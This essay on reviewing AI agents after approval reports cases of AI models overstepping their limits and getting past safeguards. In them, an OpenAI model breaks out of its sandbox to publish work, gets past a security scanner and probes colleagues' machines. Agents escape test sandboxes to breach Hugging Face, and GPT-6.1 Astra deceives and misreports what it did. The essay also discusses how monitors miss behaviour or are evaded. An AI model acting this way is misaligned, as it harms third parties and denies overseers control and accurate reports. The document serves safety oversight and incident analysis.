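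A better elicitation method may reveal a capability even when no incident has occurred. Staff should then use the new method to rerun the tests that supported the approval, and start a full review if a score crosses an alarm level. This work is urgent if users already have the method, as OpenAI's customers did when the published ARC-AGI-3 score understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do.

### OpenAI's long-running model

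In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods and let some employees use it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes what went wrong.

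The existing evaluations had missed the unwanted behaviour. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this model often kept trying. Many of the safety controls also checked one action at a time, which suits an assistant that does a few things and then waits for a reply.

In one case, staff asked the model to improve on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then publishing its work. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task, and a test that ended after 45 minutes would have missed the escape.

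OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. No one was harmed, but the case illustrates that pausing a model after a late discovery doesn't take back what it has already sent out.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it found a way past the scanner and told the user what it was doing. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a control that checked single actions was likely to miss the purpose of the sequence.

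The new model's greater persistence was a propensity, but it also gave the model time to find weaknesses that its predecessors never reached. The original tests could have missed this even if they had measured performance on short tasks perfectly.

OpenAI paused internal access and turned the observed failures into new evaluations. It found that improvement on these led to safer behaviour in real use. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions, and can pause a session and alert the user. Users can now inspect long sessions more easily, and can let the model continue if the alert is false.

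Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model explored computers it had no good reason to enter and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. That outcome was mild partly by luck, so a stricter reviewer might have rated the attempt as more serious.

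OpenAI doesn't give the number of situations or the share of bad actions that the safeguards caught. It also notes that the model may not repeat the same misbehaviour in a rerun. The result therefore supports a limited return better than a general release. OpenAI restored only limited internal access, with continued monitoring, and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

The safeguards were deliberately cautious at first, and OpenAI has since adjusted them to interrupt people less often. Each adjustment could weaken the evidence that justified restoring access. Staff can check for this by rerunning the recreated situations after every change to the monitor.

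### Warning signs that didn't stop a test

OpenAI published that account on the same day that it connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The approval in this case covered a test. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations in sandboxes it had tested and validated. The agents got out of their isolated environment, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the break-in.

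OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all internal evaluations. Its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, covered most internal use of coding agents but not these evaluations. After the incident, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's harness and system prompt could reduce a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of evaluation by a factor of more than 100. The product's good behavior was therefore weak evidence of how the same model would behave without the product's protections.

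People at OpenAI had seen several warning signs, some of which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. The staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
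- On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down a shared service. The security team opened an incident the next day, repaired the faults it knew about and later let the evaluations resume.

The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board. They repaired the service and restarted the work, which would have been reasonable if the service had been the only problem. A reviewer who had seen all the signs would also have asked why agents that were supposed to work separately were cooperating, and whether to restart them before finding out. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access, and three days later they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI discovered this only after a security alert on 19 July.

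OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only 7 to 13 July. The outside investigation therefore explains little about the delay, and the account of what staff overlooked in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI.

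### The pauses after July

OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights. In its research clusters, it also stopped frontier models from running any task that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item, as OpenAI explained in August. Some work could resume under the new controls, while other work had to wait for further changes. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research when moving work to the new environments.

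The company separately paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence about the models' behaviour from smaller runs. Starting with smaller runs makes sense after a surprise, because they can show whether the safeguards work before a larger run depends on them.

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they are expected to pause the activity behind any alert in the most serious category unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

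The new system faced a real case on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the run ended about two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert belonged to the most serious class, the responders missed their deadline by about two hours. OpenAI has since built Control Room, which ITHome reports can halt a task's further output within 35 seconds, but only after someone gives a stop order.

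After that breach, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. During the halt, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the strengthened environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed on 1 October without internet access. This gave OpenAI better grounds for restarting than the July repairs had, because it had looked for weaknesses besides the one the model had used.

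Outsiders still can't confirm all of the repairs. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

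### A problem found before release

OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra while it could still refuse approval. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and didn't always describe accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

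These are mostly problems of propensity, like the ones in the long-running model. OpenAI also had to weigh them against usefulness, since a model that gives up less easily may be more likely to carry on without permission. A review that measured only how many tasks the new model completed could have counted this persistence as an improvement.

Customers didn't have the model yet, so OpenAI had no customer logs to search and no customers to move to another version. It could keep offering the earlier model. The long-running model had taken more work to deal with, even though only employees had used it.

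Outsiders can't use the case to judge which tests work. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations that the original report didn't identify. Catching this problem also doesn't show that the tests would have caught others. OpenAI warns in a September addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the earlier model, that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

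### From narrower access to withdrawal

An organisation that finds a problem after approval can respond in five main ways, listed here from mildest to most severe. Each response should end when evidence resolves the original concern, however long that takes.

| Response | What the organisation does | What should end it | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the access | Removes a tool, shortens runs or limits who can use the agent | The agent passes tests with the wider access restored | Anyone with a copy can restore the access |
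| Add safeguards | Adds monitoring, human approval or automatic blocking | Tests without the safeguard show that the agent no longer needs it | Anyone with a copy can remove them |
| Roll back | Returns to an earlier version | The newer version passes tests based on the failure | Copies of the newer version remain in use |
| Suspend | Stops all use during an investigation | Staff know the cause, have searched the logs, and have had someone else test the repair | The developer can stop only its own service |
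| Withdraw | Ends the approval and locks away or deletes the model | Only a new approval, with new evidence | Copies remain in use |

Narrowing access works when the danger depends on something the organisation can remove. If the coding agent leaks records by email, its owner can take away the email tool and leave the agent's other tools running. Adding a safeguard instead keeps the agent more useful, but the organisation then depends on the safeguard and has to keep testing it.

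Rolling back helps only if the earlier version lacks the problem. When a better prompting method reveals a capability, the earlier version may have it too, so testers should try the method on that version before the rollback. The earlier version may also lack recent security fixes.

Suspension is the safest choice while nobody knows the cause, but it can also do harm. OpenAI could pause an internal research model without cutting off any customers, but a hospital that relies on an agent to pass on test results needs another way to deliver them before it can switch the agent off. An organisation should therefore plan the replacement when it first approves the agent.

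Responses can start strict and loosen over time. After July, OpenAI began with a broad stop and relaxed it as evidence arrived about each kind of work. This is usually safer than starting with a mild restriction and tightening it after each incident, especially when the harm would be hard to undo.

Publishing a model's weights removes most of these options, because every response in the table requires control over the copies that people use. OpenAI could quarantine its research model because it still held the weights. A developer that has published the weights can warn users, release a safer version and ask hosting companies to remove the old one, but some users will keep the old version. The developer also can't see what people do with private copies, so it loses monitoring as a trigger. The review before publication therefore has to allow for whatever anyone may discover later, and a wide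 safety buffer matters much more than it does for a model the developer can switch off.

### Can monitoring replace repeated reviews?

There is a good case for relying more on monitoring. Reviewers have to guess how people will use an agent, while monitoring shows how they do use it. Monitoring also runs all the time, so it can catch a change that nobody announced. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, its expanded monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that such monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers, which may be cheaper than frequent full reviews and the delays they cause.

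The monitors would probably do worse against something new than they did in the replay, because OpenAI had improved them specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. The September breach is stronger evidence because that event was new to the system, though it also involved unauthorised internet access.

Time matters as much as detection. Monitoring prevents harm only if

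time to raise an alert + time to decide + time to stop the agent < time until the harm

In the July replay, even responders who took two and a half hours to act would have had more than a day to spare. But a mistaken bank transfer may take less than a second. The organisation needs a limit that blocks actions like that beforehand, because an alert would only start an investigation after the money had moved.

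The most serious objection is that a monitor sees only what someone, or the agent itself, has already attempted. Suppose the agent does something dangerous in a share q of its sessions, and the monitor catches a share r of those cases. Over N sessions,

expected alerts = N · q · r

If the agent shows the dangerous behaviour in one in 50,000 sessions and monitoring catches 80% of those cases, then 100,000 sessions produce 1.6 alerts on average, and there is about a 20% chance of none. If no one has asked for the behaviour and the agent has had no reason to try it, there will be no alerts, however capable the agent is. A month without alerts shows that the behaviour is rare in present use, but not what would happen with different users or after someone adds an email tool.

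Reviews have the same weakness as monitoring, since testers also see only what they try. But testers can deliberately try a dangerous action in a closed environment, with invented records, before a real user or agent does. This is a decisive reason to prefer review over monitoring for an ability that could cause a catastrophe on its first use.

Monitors can also become less reliable as models improve. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning substantially harder for people to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra sometimes avoided detection in monitoring tests. A customer that rents a model is worse placed to monitor it than its developer, because the customer can usually see the agent's actions but not the model's internal activity.

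Monitoring can justify longer gaps between routine reviews if an agent's model, tools and users stay the same. It can't replace a review before the agent gets a new model or a consequential new tool, because there is no record yet of how the agent behaves with either. Routine reviews should also test the monitor by having the current model attempt known kinds of misbehaviour in a sandbox and counting how many attempts the monitor catches.
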